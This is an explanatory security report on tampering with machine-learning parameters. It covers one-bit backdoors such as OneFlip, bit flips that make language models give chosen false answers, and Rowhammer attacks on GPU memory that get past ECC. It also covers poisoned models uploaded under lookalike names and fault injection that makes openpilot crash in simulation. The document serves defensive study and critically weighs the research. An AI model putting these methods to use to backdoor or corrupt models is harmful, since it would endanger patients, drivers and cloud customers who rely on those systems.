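Earlier methods for planting a backdoor in a model already in use needed tens or hundreds of bit flips. Li and colleagues introduced OneFlip, which needs only one in a full-precision model. They tested it on everyday photographs, ImageNet and German traffic signs, using several architectures. On average, the models gave the attacker's chosen answer for 99.6% of images with a trigger, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.06%. If the 0.06% is in percentage points, that is 6 extra mistakes in 10,000 images, which an ordinary accuracy test would be unlikely to reveal.

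Flipping one bit can be enough to create a backdoor if the attacker designs the trigger to suit that flip. Suppose a unit near the end of a network has a value close to zero for nearly all ordinary images. A flip that enlarges the weight connecting this unit to the answer "stop sign" then makes almost no difference in normal use. But the attacker can calculate a pattern that raises the unit's value, and the network then classifies any image containing that pattern as a stop sign.

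An attacker has to know the model well to plan this. *Deep TROJ* (2024), which presents another such attack, makes the usual assumption that the attacker knows or can work out the weights and where the machine stores them. ID Tech Wire's *OneFlip Attack Shows How a Single Bit Flip Can Backdoor AI* adds that OneFlip requires deep technical knowledge and access to the target system. According to the security site CISO2CISO, the researchers demonstrated it on DDR3 memory, an older type. The 99.6% is therefore the trigger's success rate once the right bit has flipped, and does not include the chance of failing to flip that bit.

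*Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents SOLEFLIP as the first method to plant a backdoor in a quantised model by flipping a single bit.

### Flipping only the signs

The Bit-Flip Attack has to run the network many times to find which bits to flip. Galil and colleagues found that an attacker who can read and change the weights may not need to run it at all. Their method flips the sign bits of the largest weights in the first ten layers.

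They justify choosing large weights with an approximation. At the end of training, the loss is near a low point, so its slope is close to zero and its curvature, H, determines how much a change hurts. Flipping the sign of a weight w changes it by 2w, which raises the loss by about

½ × H × (2w)² = 2Hw²

If the curvature is similar across a layer, doubling the size of a weight makes its sign flip four times as harmful.

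A weight's layer matters as much as its size. In ShuffleNetV2, a compact image classifier, the largest weights are in the later layers, and flipping the sign of the largest one reduced accuracy by only 0.13% of its original value. Flipping the sign of the largest weight in the first ten layers reduced accuracy by 93.9%. Rakin and colleagues had found the same pattern in VGG16, a network that sorts tiny photographs into ten classes. Twenty bit flips in the first layer reduced its accuracy to that of random guessing, but twenty in the last layer left it 84.6% accurate. An error in an early layer passes through all the later layers and can grow on the way.

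Galil and colleagues also flip only one sign in each filter, or grid of weights, of a convolutional network. For example, a filter with the weights 1 and −1 subtracts the brightness of one pixel from that of its neighbour. If both pixels have a brightness of 0.8, the result is zero, and the filter correctly detects no edge. If the −1 becomes 1, the result is 1.6, and the filter detects an edge where there is none. But if the original 1 also becomes −1, the filter subtracts again and can still detect edges, although its outputs have the opposite sign.

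With ten flips, 43 of the 48 image classifiers lost more than 60% of their original accuracy. ResNet-50 lost 99.8% of its accuracy after two flips. The Bit-Flip Attack by Rakin and colleagues used 11 flips on an 8-bit version of the network. The two counts are not directly comparable because the top bit of an 8-bit integer does more than change the sign.

Models that locate objects in a picture failed too. Flipping one bit in Mask R-CNN lowered its main score for finding objects from 0.38 to 0.01. One altered version still outlined a dog correctly but mislabeled it. Another model, YOLOv8-seg, missed the dog and reported a bird on its tail. A car's planning software could react wrongly to either mistake, although these tests used everyday photographs.

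Language models varied more. Galil and colleagues tested three of them on 50 mathematics problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 78% to zero after two flips and kept repeating the same sentence. Nemotron Nano needed 32 flips, and the smaller Qwen3-4B needed 14. Flipping exponent bits did more damage, and one well-chosen flip brought each model to zero. With only 50 problems, small differences between the models mean little, but a fall from 39 correct answers to none is not due to chance. A hospital would also notice a report-writing model that failed in this way.

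### Making a language model give a chosen false answer

A wrong fact is harder to notice in a fluent report. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) tried to change a language model's answers to two questions, who the first president of the United States was and which mountain is the highest, while leaving its other answers alone. Their method searches for flips much as the 2019 attack does, but its loss counts only the words of the false answer. From the 100 most promising flips, it picks the one that best balances progress towards the false answer against damage on an unrelated test. Finding each flip takes about seven minutes on a server with two powerful graphics cards.

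The method worked on three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and needed 3 to 14 bit flips to produce plausible false answers. The 8-bit versions needed about as many flips as the 16-bit ones. The table shows results for the 16-bit version of one model, Qwen3-8B. "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" are answers unrelated to the questions. The last three columns give scores out of 100 after the attack.

| False answer | Flips | Reading comprehension | Mathematics | General knowledge |
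|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Henry Harrison | 1 | 75 | 84 | 49 |
| Sakiko | 8 | 69 | 68 | 33 |
| Mount Chimborazo | 3 | 78 | 83 | 62 |
| Mount Anon | 14 | 59 | 61 | 36 |
| Harrison and Chimborazo | 4 | 76 | 81 | 48 |
| Sakiko and Anon | 32 | 52 | 60 | 32 |

Plausible wrong answers are easier to produce with bit flips because the model already gives them fairly high scores. When Llama 3.1, another of the three models, was about to write "George", it scored that word 26.4, "John" 17.4 and the beginning of "Sakiko" 10.3. The flips have to close a gap of 9 points for John Adams and 16 for Sakiko. A report-writing model might therefore be easier to push towards a plausible wrong diagnosis than an absurd one, but Guo and colleagues did not test medical questions.

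Guo and colleagues claim the attacks cause "almost no or minor degradation" on unrelated inputs. Their comparisons leave out the models' scores before the attack, so the claim is hard to check. The general-knowledge results cast some doubt on it, since the model scored 62 after the Chimborazo attack but only 48 or 49 after the two attacks involving Harrison. Two questions are too few to estimate how often the method would work on others. They also mention separate research in which bit flips removed a language model's safety training.

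### Whether the attacker must know the weights

All these attacks choose which bits to flip by reading the weights. Keeping a model secret therefore also protects it from well-aimed bit flips, but only partly, as Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) found in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*.

The CoarseHammer attack exploits the fact that a network quantised to 8 bits usually keeps a few small groups of parameters at higher precision, which takes little extra space and improves accuracy. These are mainly the biases in image networks and, in language models, the weights that keep the magnitude of the network's internal values steady.

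The −0.2 in the nine-parameter network is such a bias. If the weights and inputs both have a scale of 0.01, their products have a scale of 0.0001, and the network stores the bias on that scale as the 32-bit integer −2,000. Flipping the bit worth 1,048,576 changes the bias by about 105, whereas flipping one bit of an 8-bit weight changes that weight by at most 1.28. Eighteen of the bias's 32 bits cause a change bigger than 1.28, so the attacker does not have to hit a particular one. The network adds the bias for every input, and a large enough error keeps the unit's output at its highest or lowest possible value whatever the image shows.

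This also helps explain why quantised networks seem so resistant to random flips. In the six image and speech networks that Abumandour and colleagues tested, the 8-bit weights make up 90.3% to 99.8% of the parameter bits, so a random flip nearly always hits one of them. Measured by the squared change, a flip in a typical group of biases disturbed the output scores 65 to 12,000 times as much as a flip in the weights.

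The researchers first assumed that every bit they picked at random from these sensitive groups would flip. Within 32 flips, the six networks fell to chance accuracy (the score from always giving the most common answer) in at least 89.8% of runs. Four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters did so within 64 flips in at least 81.5% of runs. On four of the six smaller networks, typical successful runs needed 2 to 4 flips, while the Bit-Flip Attack needed 6 to 19 even though it uses the weights' values.

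The attack also works on memory where few bits can flip. In simulations with only one vulnerable bit in 100 million, it succeeded in up to 84% of runs, while the Bit-Flip Attack never succeeded. On a real desktop computer, a typical run reduced each of the four language models to chance accuracy, and the attack lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on a ten-class task from 96.1% to 21.6%.

If a hospital keeps fine-tuning its model, an attacker's list of chosen bits goes out of date, but the biases stay in the same places. Abumandour and colleagues kept training the six networks while flipping up to four bits in each round. After 50 rounds, every run on four of the networks had reached chance accuracy. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 recovered some accuracy between flips but ended with average accuracies of 16.4% and 24.6%.

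CoarseHammer still requires knowledge of the architecture and a way to run code on the same machine as the model. It also causes only general failure, because an attacker who doesn't know the weights can't predict which wrong answers will result. To produce a chosen error, the attacker needs better information. In one attack the researchers describe, the attacker studies a public language model with the same architecture and then flips the corresponding bits in the target. Keeping the weights secret therefore makes a hidden error harder to plant but does much less to prevent general failure.

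An attacker can also get around secret weights by changing the program code that runs the network. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, flipped a bit in this code. This is not parameter tampering, so checking the parameters would reveal nothing wrong.

### Simpler models

Hospitals also use simpler models, such as the logistic regression that estimated a patient's risk of stroke. In *On the Effect of Bit-Level Parameter Perturbations in Machine Learning*, Raghapur and Stamp (2026) tested whether such models tolerate bit flips better than neural networks. They trained several models to recognise malicious Android apps from 215 yes-or-no features, stored each parameter in 8 bits, and repeatedly made the most harmful flip they could find.

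The most fragile model was a linear support vector machine, which adds up one weight for each feature an app has and checks whether the total is positive. Its accuracy fell from 98.7% to 94.2%, 79.5%, 61.8%, 57.6% and 57.4% over the first five bit flips. Harmless apps make up 57.4% of the collection, so after five flips the detector was no more accurate than a program that called every app harmless. Logistic regression also adds up weighted features, so it may be similarly fragile, but the researchers did not test it.

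The accuracy of a hidden Markov model, which classifies an app by the probability of its feature sequence, fell from 91.4% to 79.4% after five bit flips and to about 57% after 24. A more complex support vector machine stayed close to its original accuracy through many flips. It compares each app with many stored examples, and each flip changes the influence of only one.

Two small neural networks lost accuracy gradually, and Raghapur and Stamp conclude that classical models may be more vulnerable than neural ones. But their search through all the layers of a network probably missed some of the most harmful bits, because it considered only the weights with the steepest effect on the loss. When they attacked only the output layer of one network, its accuracy fell almost to chance within 13 flips. The search through all the layers did less damage, even though it could have chosen the same flips.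 For the classical models, the researchers tried the possible flips directly.

The fragility of the output layer also contrasts with the image networks, whose early layers were the weak point. Neither pattern holds for every model, so a supplier has to test its own model to find out which parameters need the most protection.

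## How attackers reach stored parameters

Anyone with permission to write to the model file can change its parameters without any special technique. An attacker without that permission may still be able to change them by disturbing the memory chips that hold the model. Since 2025, researchers have shown this on graphics cards that run AI models.

### How Rowhammer flips a bit

Computers and graphics cards store running programs and their data in DRAM, which holds each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. The cells are arranged in rows, and their charge slowly leaks away, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. To read a single number, the chip activates the whole row that contains it, which makes the charge in neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. If a program activates one row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose so much charge that its bit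 flips. A full charge stands for 1 in some cells and 0 in others, so flips happen in both directions.

The attacker's program reads only its own rows, so it needs no permission to access the damaged row, which may belong to another program or customer.

Newer memory tends to need less hammering because its cells are smaller and closer together. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites earlier measurements in which the fewest activations that flipped a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3, an older type of computer memory, to 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type used in phones. The graphics card tested in the paper needed about 12,300. Nearly 500,000 activations fit between two refreshes on that card, about 40 times as many as an attacker needs.

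Memory makers have therefore added a defence in which the chip detects unusually heavy use of a row and refreshes the neighbouring rows early. But it can track only a few rows at a time, so attackers get round it by activating many other rows as decoys. They also have to search each card for weak cells, because these differ from chip to chip.

### How error-correcting memory repairs a bit

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data. The usual kind repairs one wrong bit in a group and detects two. A small version protects four data bits with four check bits, in positions numbered 1 to 8. The data bits 1011 go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The memory then sets the bits in positions 1, 2 and 4 so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

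- Check 1: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- Check 2: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- Check 4: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

The bit in position 8 makes the total number of 1s even, so the memory stores 01100110. If one of the first seven bits flips, the total becomes odd, and the numbers of the failed checks add up to the position of the wrong bit.

| Flipped positions | Word read back | Failed checks | Total number of 1s | Response |
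|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 01100010 | 2 and 4 | Odd | Flips bit 6 back |
| 3 and 6 | 01000010 | 1 and 4 | Even | Reports an error it cannot repair |
| 3, 6 and 7 | 01000000 | 2 | Odd | Flips bit 2 and reports a successful repair |

ECC cannot tell three flipped bits from one flipped bit elsewhere in the word, so it "repairs" the wrong bit. In the last row, this repair turns the word into 00000000, so the data bits read 0000 instead of 1011 and the computer continues without reporting an error. ECC therefore stops attackers who can flip only one bit per word, but not those who can flip three.

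### Eight flips on a workstation card

GPUHammer, by researchers at the University of Toronto, was the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a separate graphics card. The card was an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation model with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory that cloud companies also rent out. The team tested four banks, or blocks of memory, and found a total of eight bits they could flip.

In this attack, two customers take turns on the same card, and ECC is off. One customer, the attacker, finds a weak bit in their own share of the memory and releases the piece that contains it. The memory manager in the experiment reuses released memory immediately, so the other customer's model can end up on the weak bit. The attacker then hammers the rows around it.

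The researchers tried four of the eight bits on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two of the bits fell on the top exponent bit of a weight. Flipping one of these lowered ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 80.26% to 0.08%, and flipping the other lowered it to 0.02%, which is no better than guessing. The other two bits fell in the fraction, and flips there lowered ResNet50's accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points.

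These were the worst results from 50 attempts per model, with a different weight on the weak bit each time. Far fewer attempts would usually be enough, since the most damaging of eight destroyed more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average. But the model has to move in memory before each new attempt, so a service that seldom reloads its model would give an attacker few chances. The attacker also can't choose the weight, so they can't force a specific wrong diagnosis. On models with 32-bit weights, none of the flips hit the top exponent bit. The team did not attack 8-bit models, which a single flip seldom harms.

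Nvidia responded in July 2025 by urging customers to turn on ECC, according to The Hacker News (2025). ECC would have stopped GPUHammer, but Lin and colleagues found that it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. Its check bits also take up about 6% of the memory, or 3 gigabytes on an A6000. The team later found two cloud providers that rent out such cards with ECC off by default.

### From a flipped bit to the whole computer

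*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used Rowhammer to target a graphics card's page table, a less crude approach than corrupting one weight at random. The card uses this table to translate a program's memory addresses into physical locations. The table also keeps programs apart, because a program can reach only the locations in its own entries.

A bit flip in one of the attacker's page table entries changes where that entry points. The researchers arranged for it to point to another part of the page table, which let their program rewrite its own entries and read or change anything in the card's memory.

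They used this access to copy a language model's weights. In another test, they changed a single branch instruction in Nvidia's library for multiplying matrices, and the accuracy of the models that used it fell from as much as 80% to zero. They did not rewrite any weights, but the same access would have let them. An attacker could then plant a backdoor that needs hundreds of changed bits as easily as one that needs a single bit.

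The attack also gave the researchers root access to the host computer. The graphics card leaves messages in main memory for its driver, the software that controls it, and the driver used the values in them without checking them. The researchers forged a message that made the driver overwrite its own data. The IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, was on but did not prevent this, because the card is allowed to use the part that holds the messages. Two other teams also took over the host, but only with the IOMMU off, which Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes as the default setting.

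Unlike GPUHammer, this attack doesn't need a second customer on the card. Any user who can run an ordinary program on the card could take over the machine, though the attack needed ECC to be off. The team reported the problem in November 2025, and Nvidia told them it might update its security notice.

### Getting past error correction

Nvidia's advice to turn on ECC worked as long as attackers could cause only a few scattered bit flips. In August 2026, the Toronto group published a much stronger method, which hammers the rows next to the target for more of the time between refreshes. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, tested it on four workstation cards with ECC off, hammering each of four banks for 24 hours. The last two columns count flips that fell within the same 16 bytes of data.

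| Card | Flips with GPUHammer | Flips with GPUThor | Double flips | Triple flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 53 | 0 |

Nvidia does not publish how its ECC works. The researchers infer from their tests that it uses one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data, and that the code corrects one error and detects two. The inference can't be quite right, because a code needs at least nine check bits to detect every double error in 128 bits of data. Nvidia's version must either miss some double errors or arrange its check bits differently.

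The team could test ECC only on the A6000, which they owned. They had rented the other three cards from a cloud provider whose customers can't turn ECC on and so can't follow Nvidia's advice to use it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports root access with ECC on for all four cards, but the paper demonstrates it only on the A6000.

On that card, the attack caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, about one for every hour of hammering. Each error stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. Since a reset on a cloud system can take about 20 minutes, an attacker could take a radiology service offline for a total of roughly five and a half hours a day. The attack also caused one triple flip, for which ECC wrongly flipped a fourth bit and the card reported a successful correction.

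The researchers found two ways to take over the computer despite ECC. A triple flip in the page table works as it would without ECC, because the card doesn't detect it. A double flip can also work, because programs can keep running for up to 10 milliseconds after the card detects it. The attacker's program needs less than one millisecond to use the damaged entry and give itself root access, which remains after the card crashes. The double-flip attack works only if the IOMMU is off.

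ECC still made the attack much slower. With ECC off, the researchers needed about a minute on each card to find a suitable flip and take control. With ECC on, finding the right combination of bits on the A6000 took about four days, and the final step took less than two minutes.

Lin and colleagues did not try to alter a model's weights with ECC enabled. Flipping the weights' bits directly would work poorly, because double flips crash the card and the tests on four banks produced only one silent triple flip. An attacker would do better to take over the machine through the page table and then edit the weights with ordinary software.

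Nvidia issued new guidance in August 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares research computers, summarises it for administrators. Nvidia still recommends ECC, but in combination with the IOMMU, closer control over who shares a card, and monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets. It recommends its data-centre products for systems that need more assurance. OSG warns that ECC isn't a complete fix and that a driver update alone won't solve a hardware problem. The Next Web reports that the exploit code will become public on 15 November.

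### Other types of memory

| Memory | Nvidia products tested | Bit flips |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | Yes |
| GDDR6 | A10, L4, L40, laptop RTX 3080 and newer workstation cards | None |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | None |
| HBM2 | A30 | None |
| HBM2e | A100 | None, but tested only with the weaker GPUHammer |
| HBM3 and GDDR7 | None | Unknown |

A card marked "none" in this table may still be vulnerable. GPUThor tested only one gigabyte of memory on each of these other cards, and Lin and colleagues say that a more sophisticated attack might work. On the same A6000, one method produced 22 bit flips and another produced more than 57,000. HBM3, used in large data-centre cards, and GDDR7 have ECC inside the memory chips, which makes an attack harder. However, Rowhammer has already defeated this kind of ECC in DDR5, the current main memory for desktop computers and servers.

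The three Toronto papers do not test a driving computer or a medical device. Their results provide little evidence about cars and scanners with small embedded computers, many of which use a different type of memory, low-power LPDDR. Other researchers have flipped bits in LPDDR memory in phones, in one case by using the phone's graphics unit.

### Replacing the model file

An attacker who can write to the model file can use an ordinary program to change a single weight or replace them all, without causing a memory fault. For example, an attacker could fine-tune a copy of a radiology model until it overlooks one kind of tumour, then save it under the original file name. The architecture is the same, so the new file normally has the same size and loads without an error.

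This gives the attacker much more control than flipping bits. They don't have to find the few most damaging bits or hope that a weak memory cell is in the right place. They can also test the altered model on ordinary scans beforehand and adjust it until nobody is likely to notice the difference.

On a device that compiles the model for its own graphics chip, an attacker can replace the compiled engine, which the supplier's checksum does not cover.

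### Compromised updates and public downloads

An attacker who alters a model file on one hospital's server affects only that hospital, but one who gets into the supplier's development system can alter the model before the supplier sends it to every customer. Digital signatures don't help if the supplier signs the altered file, because a signature shows only who released the file.

The best-known supply-chain attack involved program code, not model weights. Intruders added malicious code to network-management software from the US company SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed the signed update before the attack came to light in December 2020. Weights would be harder for a developer to inspect than code, because a changed number among millions doesn't look suspicious.

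Suppliers can also bring in altered weights themselves by building a product on a model from a public repository. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated the risk by editing the weights of GPT-J-6B, a freely available language model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The company then uploaded the edited model to the model-sharing site Hugging Face under a name one letter different from that of the real developer, EleutherAI. The edit barely changed the model's score on a standard test. The falsehood was harmless, but the same method could plant a wrong medical fact.

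Criminals also use false names to distribute files. In May 2026, people downloaded malware from a fake OpenAI repository. It contained no altered weights, so the incident is not evidence that anyone is spreading tampered models this way.

The two dangers can overlap, because some model formats can contain program code as well as numbers. Older PyTorch files, for instance, can run code as soon as someone loads them. A downloaded model with good weights could therefore let an attacker change the weights of another model on the same machine.

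### Editing weights in a running program

Once malicious code is running on a machine, it may be able to change the weights in memory without changing the model file. Operating systems let administrators write to other programs' memory, a function developers use to find bugs. Code inside the program that runs the model, such as a tampered add-on, doesn't need administrator rights, because the weights are in that program's own memory.

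Checking the file on disk would not reveal a change made to the parameters in memory. A restart removes the change and most of the evidence, so the attacker has to make the change again after each restart or leave behind code that does so.

Malicious code with these rights doesn't need Rowhammer, which helps an attacker who can run a program on the machine but has no right to access the model, such as another customer on a shared card.

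### The likeliest route in a cloud, a hospital and a car

The cloud radiology service is the most exposed to Rowhammer, but only if it shares a vulnerable card with other customers, who could then hammer the memory that holds its model. Renting a whole card prevents this. Lin and colleagues add that Nvidia's system for dividing a card into separate parts also keeps customers' data out of the same memory bank. There appears to be no public report of anyone using Rowhammer on a graphics card outside a laboratory. Using a password stolen from one of the company's engineers is probably still easier, since it works whatever memory the card has and lets the attacker choose how to alter the parameters.

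File replacement is the most realistic route on a hospital's own server, because intruders already obtain the access it requires. In 2024, criminals used stolen login details to get into Change Healthcare, a large US processor of medical payments, and encrypted its systems for ransom. An intruder who can encrypt the files on a hospital server can also overwrite a model there, although someone tampering with diagnoses, unlike a ransom gang, would want to go unnoticed. Rowhammer becomes plausible if the hospital lets researchers or other staff run their own programs on the graphics card that analyses patients' scans. If ECC is also off, the conditions would closely resemble those in the GPUBreach experiment.

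A scanner with a built-in model normally runs only the maker's software, so an attacker can't simply start a hammering program on it. An attacker is more likely to get in through the maker's updates or the service engineer's login. This judgement is based on how such devices work rather than on a known case of altered weights.

Rowhammer is also a difficult way to attack a car. Many cars run the dashboard screen and the driving model on separate computers with separate memory. Earlier researchers have hammered memory from a web page, but doing this through the dashboard browser in such a car would not affect the driving model's memory. An attacker who gets root access to the driving computer, for example by voltage glitching, can edit the weights directly, without Rowhammer.

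The most realistic way to attack a whole fleet is through a compromised update, because it delivers the same altered model to every car, while a Rowhammer attacker would have to search each car's memory for weak cells. For a single car, the main risk is someone with physical access, or an owner who installs software from a stranger. Users of openpilot, for example, can install modified versions that other people publish, including ones with different driving models, so an owner could install maliciously altered weights themselves.

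## Tampered parameters in driving systems

A tampered weight in a driver-assistance model endangers people only if the error gets through the planning and control software between the model and the wheels. Researchers study this by fault injection, deliberately putting errors into a system to see their effects. Many use openpilot, which can drive a simulated car as well as a real one.

### From the camera to the steering

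Supercombo, the neural network in openpilot, has about 5.8 million weights. *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, by Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues, describes how its outputs control the car. From camera images, Supercombo estimates where the lane lines and road edges are, how far away the car ahead is, and which path to follow. One planner uses these estimates to plan steering, and another uses them to plan acceleration and braking. A controller turns both plans into commands, which reach the car through the panda.

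*Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh, 2018) tested an early version whose main control loop ran 100 times a second. The loop calculated the steering torque from the planned path and the current steering angle, and the acceleration from the car's own speed and the distance and speed of the car ahead. That version measured the distance mainly by radar, which a wrong weight in the network cannot affect, but it took the path from the camera alone.

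Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, 30 metres behind another, and its software aims for a gap of 2 seconds. Distance divided by speed gives 2 seconds, so the car should hold its speed. If a changed weight makes the network report 45 metres, the software calculates a gap of 3 seconds and accelerates. If another changed weight shifts both reported lane lines a metre to the right, the car moves a metre to the right. In both cases the planner and controller work correctly, but the network gives them wrong measurements.

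A brief hardware fault in a calculation usually affects one camera image, and the software makes a new estimate from the next image. A changed weight stays in memory and affects every image until the software reloads the model. Driving software also smooths its estimates over time, which suppresses a single odd value but does little against an error that repeats in every image.

### Two flipped bits in Supercombo

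There are 496 ways to flip two bits within one 32-bit weight, which makes about 2.9 billion possible faults in Supercombo. (Schmedding and colleagues give twice that number because they count each pair in both orders.) At one minute per simulated drive, testing them all would take about 5,500 years. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, therefore built STAFI, a method that searches for the most dangerous bits and the most dangerous moment to flip them:

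1. Using recorded drives, STAFI scores each weight by (g × w)², where w is the weight and g is how steeply the error in the predicted path changes with it. It keeps the 100 weights with the highest scores.
2. It flips candidate bits in these weights and measures how far the predicted path moves in the intended direction, which is forwards for acceleration and sideways for steering.
3. It keeps the flip that moves the path most, then searches for another to add to it.
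4. During the drive, it waits for a risky situation before switching to the altered model. For acceleration, this means that the car is already close to the one ahead and catching up. For steering, it means that the car is near the edge of its lane at speed.

The researchers tested STAFI in closed-loop simulation, where the model's outputs control a simulated vehicle and so change the model's next inputs. They connected openpilot to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each drive began at 35 mph, 50 metres behind another car. In the four scenarios, the lane curved, the car ahead slowed to 20 mph at an intersection, the car ahead stopped for an obstacle, or another vehicle cut in. The five fault types were acceleration, steering left, steering right, and acceleration combined with steering to either side. The researchers ran each combination of scenario and fault type 20 times, for a total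 of 400 runs of up to 60 seconds each.

The table compares the bits chosen by STAFI's search with random bits and with bits in the 50 or 20 weights that scored highest in step 1. A forward-collision hazard means the car got closer than the safe following distance. A run can include both kinds of hazard, but ends at the first collision. All figures are percentages of runs.

| Bits flipped | Moment | Forward-collision hazard | Lane departure | Hit the car ahead | Side collision |
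|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | Random | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | Chosen | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| In the top 50 weights | Random | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | Chosen | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| In the top 20 weights | Random | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| | Chosen | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| STAFI's search | Random | 31 | 68 | 21.5 | 59 |
| | Chosen | 42.25 | 76 | 24.5 | 61 |

Choosing which bits to flip mattered more than choosing when to flip them. When flipped at a random moment, the bits STAFI selected caused forward-collision hazards in 31% of runs and lane departures in 68%, compared with 0.5% and 1% for random bits. Choosing the moment as well added about 11 and 8 percentage points to these rates, and raised the total share of collisions only from 80.5% to 85.5%. It also cut the average time between the flip and the first hazard from 6.5 to 3.6 seconds, which would leave a driver less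 time to react.

Zhao and colleagues write that choosing when to tamper raised hazard and accident rates for every method, but in their own figures it made no difference for random bits and halved the forward-collision hazards for the top 20 weights. However, their "random" moments all fell between 20 and 40 seconds into the drive, when the car was already moving fast and close to the one ahead. Timing might matter more on an ordinary journey with long quiet stretches.

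The headline figure of 29.56 times as many critical faults is the sum of STAFI's two hazard rates, 118.25, divided by the strongest alternative's 4. That ratio depends heavily on how weak the alternatives were, since they all flipped only sign bits, while STAFI could also flip the more damaging exponent bits. The comparison therefore combines the effect of picking the right weights with the effect of flipping more damaging bits.

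Random flips have a larger effect when they can hit any bit. Schmedding and colleagues flipped two random bits in one Supercombo weight in each of 1,000 runs. The car crossed a lane line in 23.4% of runs, compared with 10% without a fault, and openpilot handed control back to the driver in 21.4%. Only 2.6% of runs led to serious hazards, so STAFI's search probably has a large advantage over random flips, though smaller than its table suggests.

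The 400 runs may also cover only a few different faults. If the search returned the same two bits each time for a given fault type, the researchers tested five altered models 80 times each. That would show that very dangerous pairs of bits exist, but not how common they are.

### Simulated flips and real memory

Software inserted all of these faults, so the success rates don't reflect the difficulty of flipping the right bits in a car's memory. An attacker who wants to time faults as STAFI does also needs to know the car's speed and distance from other cars at every moment, and to change the weights within seconds. Anyone who can do that probably already has software running on the driving computer and could change more than two bits.

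Zhao and colleagues chose two-bit faults because ordinary error-correcting code (ECC) memory cannot correct them. ECC still detects them, however, so the computer could stop the model and alert the driver. The search also allows the two bits to be far apart, and ECC corrects both if they fall in separate groups of bits. The results therefore apply best to memory without ECC, or to an attacker who edits the weights through software, because ECC treats such edits as ordinary data.

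The main tests used openpilot 0.8.9, a version other researchers were already using for a 2022 paper. Zhao and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on version 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network with 16-bit weights. They used two scenarios and searched only for bits that cause acceleration. In what appear to be 40 runs, the car broke the safe following distance in 35%, left its lane in 50% and hit the car ahead in 27.5%. None of these happened without a fault. The newer network therefore shares the weakness, although this smaller test provides little evidence about deliberate steering faults.

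The researchers leave tests on a real vehicle to future work. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a related experiment on a physical robot, controlled by a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. After researchers changed 100 chosen weights in the model, the robot failed its task in all 20 attempts. It succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts with the original weights and in 16 of 20 with 100 randomly chosen changes. Software again made the changes, and the robot was not a vehicle, but the result shows that chosen weight errors can disrupt a machine outside a simulator.

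### Drivers, emergency brakes and actuator limits

The STAFI paper describes no driver, no automatic emergency braking and no limits on the car's actuators. Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues used a similar set-up, with the same openpilot version and CARLA, in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022). They explain that this set-up does not use the panda, so the panda's limits are not enforced, and that they left out emergency braking. The same is probably true of STAFI. openpilot's control software has some limits of its own, which presumably still applied.

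The panda's limits on commands might not have prevented many of the crashes, because even a moderate wrong command does harm if it lasts long enough. Zhou and colleagues changed openpilot's commands instead of its weights and kept every command within those limits. The altered commands still caused hazards in 83.4% of 1,440 runs, almost always without warning to the driver.

Zhou and colleagues also simulated a driver who acts 2.5 seconds after noticing a problem. In 240 runs with a cruder acceleration attack, the driver prevented the original hazard in 200, but hard braking caused a new one in 160. The share of runs ending in a crash fell from nearly all to half. The driver prevented none of the hazards from attacks on the steering alone, because those hazards arose after 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average.

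The times in the STAFI experiment suggest how well such a driver would have done in that experiment. The table shows averages for the full method, with 80 runs for each fault type.

| Fault type | Forward-collision hazard | Lane departure | Any collision | Time to hazard | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 60% | 32.5% | 43.75% | 4.7 s | 5.3 s |
| Steering left | 33.75% | 85% | 97.5% | 2.2 s | 2.9 s |
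| Steering right | 15% | 100% | 87.5% | 1.3 s | 2.9 s |
| Acceleration and left | 50% | 87.5% | 98.75% | 7.0 s | 7.3 s |
| Acceleration and right | 52.5% | 75% | 100% | 3.5 s | 7.0 s |

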